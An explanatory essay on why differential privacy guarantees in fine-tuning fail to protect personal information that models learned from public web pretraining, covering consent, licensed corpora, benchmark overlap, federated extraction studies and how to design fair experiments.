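Differential privacy compares training with and without a private record while keeping everything else the same, including what the model has already learned from the web. A model can therefore satisfy a strict guarantee and still reveal personal information it learned from the web.

### One address, two copies

Suppose Anna's home address appears on a web page, in the minutes of a planning meeting, and in an email she sent. A company starts with a public model whose pretraining text included the web page. It fine-tunes the model on its customers' emails with user-level privacy at ε = 2. Someone later types "Anna lives at", and the model completes the address.

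The guarantee covers only the emails. It limits how much the company's model can differ from one trained on the same web page and everyone's emails except Anna's. If the model without her emails would complete the address one time in a million, adding them can raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million, ignoring δ. But if the web page had already raised the chance to 10%, removing her emails wouldn't lower it below 10%, and including them could raise it to as much as 74% under the same guarantee.

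User-level privacy also assigns each email to the person who contributed it. If a colleague's reply quotes an address from Anna's email, that copy counts as the colleague's data, and removing all the emails Anna contributed would leave it in place.

The company should tell customers what the guarantee covers instead of just calling the model privacy-preserving. It could accurately say that fine-tuning limited the combined effect of each customer's emails on the model, and give ε and δ. It should add that the model had already learned from web pages without this protection and may repeat personal details from them, even details that also appear in customers' emails. It should also say that the limit doesn't cover what other people wrote about a customer, and whether ε and δ account for the runs used to choose the settings.

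The guarantee holds for the email itself, however much the model has already seen. Sun and colleagues attacked synthetic text generated at ε = 0.5 and found narrow ranges in which the attack did better than the guarantee should allow. They suggest that exposure during pretraining might explain this, but the limit should have applied anyway, because their test put each target record into the private data or left it out at random and used the same pretrained model in both cases. Chance seems a more likely explanation, since some of these results depend on very few errors.

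### Sensitive text on the open web

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue in *Position* (2022) that calling models like the company's private is misleading. They also argue that standard tests make public pretraining look more valuable than it is, and that the approach favors models too large to run on people's own devices. The paper won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024).

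Tramèr and colleagues describe a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 could complete. He had included the number in a report to the government years earlier. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on chat messages at ε = 0.1 and assures Peter that the model hasn't violated his privacy. The company's mathematics would be correct, but the answer probably wouldn't satisfy him.

Some text ends up on the web without its authors' knowledge. GPT-2's training data included a log of several thousand chat messages in which people discussed sensitive political topics, probably unaware that anyone was recording them. A programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorized the key, and another user withdrew the money.

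One objection is that publishing the information caused the harm, not training on it. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a model can do harm by spreading information far beyond its original context, much as a person can by collecting someone's scattered details and posting them in one place. This argument is stronger for an old planning document than for something a simple search would find.

Explaining the guarantee better may not be enough. People already find differential privacy hard to understand when it covers all the data, and public pretraining adds a distinction between protected and unprotected text that they may never have agreed to. Tramèr and colleagues worry that disappointment with models trained this way could reduce trust in better uses of differential privacy, such as protecting census data.

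### Licensed text, consent and private pretraining

Developers could avoid some of these problems by pretraining only on text that anyone may legally reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, drawing on 30 sources that include research papers, patents, code and old books. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models with similar training budgets, so useful pretraining doesn't require unlicensed web text, at least at that scale.

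An open license gives permission to copy a text, but the text may still contain private information. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose such a license may not have considered language model training. Their sources include about 900,000 court cases, which can contain intimate details about people who had no say in the license. They also include every discussion on Ubuntu's online chat channels since 2004. People in a public software channel have less reason to expect privacy than those in the GPT-2 log, but they may still have revealed things they wouldn't want a model to repeat.

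The researchers used an automatic filter to remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It would probably have caught Peter's phone number. But it doesn't look for names or street addresses, so it would have missed Anna's.

Licensed text may also be less similar to private messages. The Common Pile models did relatively poorly on HellaSwag and another test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs and writing about hobbies help with HellaSwag, and that their collection contains little of either. A developer building a keyboard model might therefore have to choose between text with clearer permissions and text that resembles what users write.

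Explicit consent deals with permission more directly, but people have to know what they are agreeing to. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an app that asks users to share data to improve the product. Users may expect the developer to see their data without realizing that a model might repeat it to other users. One person's consent also doesn't cover other people whose information appears in their messages. For example, Anna's colleague could agree to share an email that contains Anna's address.

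Private pretraining, as in VaultGemma, also protects the web text, though it makes the model considerably less accurate. But the guarantee weakens if Anna's address appears in many records. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider sentence-level guarantees insufficient unless developers first remove repeated references to the same sensitive information. This is hard when each page words the information differently.

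### Tests that resemble the public data

Even if the public data is harmless, standard tests might show little about how well private training works on sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on examples of the "private" classes. CLIP, a public image model, scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which counts as perfect privacy. Private training could therefore add at most 3.8 percentage points.

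Tramèr and colleagues extend this criticism to language studies that pretrain on web text and then fine-tune on other web text, including the GPT-2 and RoBERTa study by Li and colleagues, which Tramèr co-wrote. Two image studies even had the public and private labels backwards, using a proprietary Google collection of 4 billion images as public data and ImageNet, which any researcher can download, as private data.

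A public model with little or no private training may be enough if public data represents real sensitive tasks well. Otherwise, results on familiar tasks could be a poor guide to the results a hospital or bank would get.

*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* responds with evidence that public data can help with unfamiliar image tasks, even when the public model alone does badly. On satellite images with 62 classes, CLIP alone was right 1.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Private training from scratch reached only about 10% under strict privacy budgets, while private training on CLIP's features came close to the accuracy of the same method without privacy. The gain from public features varied widely across the three tasks, from at most four percentage points on scans of lymph nodes to as many as 67 elsewhere.

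Within a single email, the grammar and greetings resemble text on the web, but the names and projects may appear nowhere else. Average accuracy depends mostly on the familiar parts, so a model can score well while learning almost nothing new. The experiments with invented creatures avoid this problem by testing only the new information, and private training did very badly on them.

### Sending data to larger models

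The argument also concerns the privacy of the people who use the finished model. Suppose a company needs a certain level of accuracy. It could fine-tune a very large public model with differential privacy and run it on a server. This protects the people in the training data, but users have to send their text to the server. Or it could fine-tune a small model without differential privacy and run it on users' devices, which keeps their text private but leaves the people in the training data unprotected.

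This dilemma arises only if a small model trained with strong privacy would be too inaccurate. Gboard's next-word model is a counterexample, but next-word prediction is a narrow task, and many other tasks need a much larger model. Tramèr and colleagues recommend more work on training small models to imitate large ones, and note that small models have attracted much more interest since their paper first appeared.

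An organization with its own servers can also avoid the problem by running an open model, but a phone user who wants the abilities of the largest models usually can't. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote, encryption that allows computation on encrypted data was still several orders of magnitude too slow for large models, and they considered protected server hardware too limited. Google now trains keyboard models on such hardware, but so far only very small ones.

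### What federated clients can extract

Keeping records at each institution doesn't stop the shared model from revealing them. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one participant could recover personal details from another's documents. They divided Chinese legal text among five simulated clients and trained LoRA adapters for ten rounds without differential privacy. One client then queried the shared model for 8,870 names, addresses, birthdays and other details that appeared in a second client's text but not in its own.

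With about a million queries, the attacker recovered between 20% and 31% of these details, depending on the model. With 45 million queries, the highest rate was 56.6%. The attacker recovered addresses, birthdays and names most often.

These rates are weaker evidence about federated training than they seem, because the models could produce most of the same details before it. In one comparison, the original Qwen model produced 2,319 of them and the fine-tuned model 2,483. For Baichuan2, another Chinese model, the numbers were 2,566 and 2,568. Hu and colleagues treat the 682 details that only the fine-tuned Qwen produced as evidence of memorization, but much of the difference between the two Qwen models' output is probably due to chance, because the original also produced 518 details that the fine-tuned one didn't.

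Masking the personal details before federated training also lowered the recovery rate for Qwen only slightly, from 22.9% to 22.7%. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the court documents in pretraining and that the masking missed some details. Some of the recovered details may also be lucky guesses, since a million attempts will produce many common names and plausible birthdays.

To rule out pretraining as the source of the recovered data, the researchers tested OLMo 2 and Llama 2, which they say were not pretrained on Chinese legal documents. Recovery after one round was 23% and 26%, respectively. Without comparable results from before fine-tuning, guessing can't be ruled out. The attack that recovered typed words from Gboard's federated training is more direct evidence of a leak. Private data may also leak through answers to public prompts.

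Differential privacy would limit how much training on any one document could raise the chance of recovering its contents. It would not protect the 2,319 details that Qwen could already produce. The clients would also have to choose whether to protect everything a client contributed or only individual documents. Protecting everything a client contributed is impractical with only five clients. With an adapter of a million weights and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the averaged update would have 200 times the norm of the largest possible signal. Running DP-SGD on each client's documents is more realistic, but its guarantee covers each document separately and doesn't extend to everything the documents reveal about a person.

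### Designing a fair comparison

A test of public data should begin with a search for overlap between the public text and the private test set. Restricted access doesn't guarantee that a dataset is new to the model. Researchers need permission to use PsyTAR, a collection of patients' posts about drug side effects, but Sun and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of its training examples also appeared in an open web collection. About half the training examples in their cancer research dataset were in OLMo 2's pretraining data.

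Removing exact copies isn't enough. Marek and colleagues found that text from the same source as the pretraining data leaked about as much as text the model had seen. Documents written after the model's training cutoff are safer.

To test whether public text chosen to resemble customers' emails improves a private model, a developer could compare five runs.

| Public training | Private training | Purpose |
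|---|---|---|
| Random text | None | Shows what is possible without private data |
| None | With differential privacy | Shows whether public text helps at all |
| Random text | With differential privacy | Gives the simple method to beat |
| Selected text | With differential privacy | Tests the new method |
| Selected text | Without clipping or noise | Shows the cost of privacy |

The gain from selection is the difference between the two private runs with public text. Without the other runs, a good final score can be hard to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which privately fine-tuned models did almost as well as non-private ones on medical images. The study didn't include a baseline trained privately from scratch, so they couldn't tell how much the public data had contributed.

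A non-private version of the random-text run would also help show whether selection is especially useful under noise or simply provides better text. Ganesh and colleagues base their explanation of public pretraining on this kind of difference between private and non-private training.

The runs also need comparable resources. If selection uses part of the privacy budget, the random-text run should use that part for fine-tuning. Scoring millions of web pages also takes computation, which the random-text run could use to train on more text. Kandpal and colleagues set a good example for comparing datasets by training otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each. Because part of their own collection resembled test questions, they also trained a model without that part, and most results barely changed.

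Tuning also uses privacy budget. If a developer tries 20 settings at ε = 1 each and releases the best model, the total under the simplest accounting is ε = 20. More careful selection methods can lower this total, and choosing settings on public stand-in data uses no privacy budget.

Tuning the training settings can also weaken protection in ways ε doesn't show. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned from the same starting point, on the same data and with the same ε and δ, but with different training settings. The models memorized very different amounts, and settings that improved performance often increased memorization. A fair test should therefore measure memorization as well as accuracy.

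### How often reported gains survive

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, repeated the experiments behind 11 methods claimed to achieve record results. Their results were consistent with the original claims for all 11. When they changed the dataset, the model or the privacy budget, only seven consistently kept their advantage.

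The count of seven may be too high. One of the seven methods trains a small share of the weights, and it scored 42.9% on a dataset of photographed scenes, compared with 67.9% for training only the last layer. Another was Bao's earlier method. By the study's assessment, only three of the 11 original papers accounted for the privacy cost of tuning.

One of the failures shows how public pretraining can hide the real cause of a good result. A paper introduced a new way of clipping gradients and tested it only on powerful pretrained models. When Bao and Bindschaedler used one of these models with ordinary clipping, it reached 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for the new method. The result with ordinary clipping was also a new record, which they attribute to the strong model and some tuning.

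They also found that public data can help for reasons unrelated to its content. Pretraining on satellite images gave 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while pretraining on images generated by random mathematical processes, which contain no personal information, gave 72.5%. A similar control for language models would be pretraining on unrelated or artificial text, to separate the benefit of the public text's content from the benefit of a better starting point.

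The study covers image models trained in one place, so its success rate may not apply to language models or federated training. The 11 methods were also not a random sample. Even if they had been, seven successes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 89%.

Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same image model 500 times at ε = 4, changing only the random seed, and accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. A researcher who reported only the best runs could easily make a useless method look good. Choosing a seed for its accuracy can also break the privacy guarantee, which depends on unpredictable noise.

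Their rule of thumb for the number of runs needed in a paired comparison is 16/d², where d is the difference in accuracy divided by the standard deviation. For the model above, the standard deviation was 0.93 points, so reliably detecting a half-point gain would take about 55 runs of each method. Results varied much less when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points at ε = 1, so a few runs could be enough. The mid-training experiments used three runs of each setup and started from random weights, so their differences of less than a point are especially uncertain.
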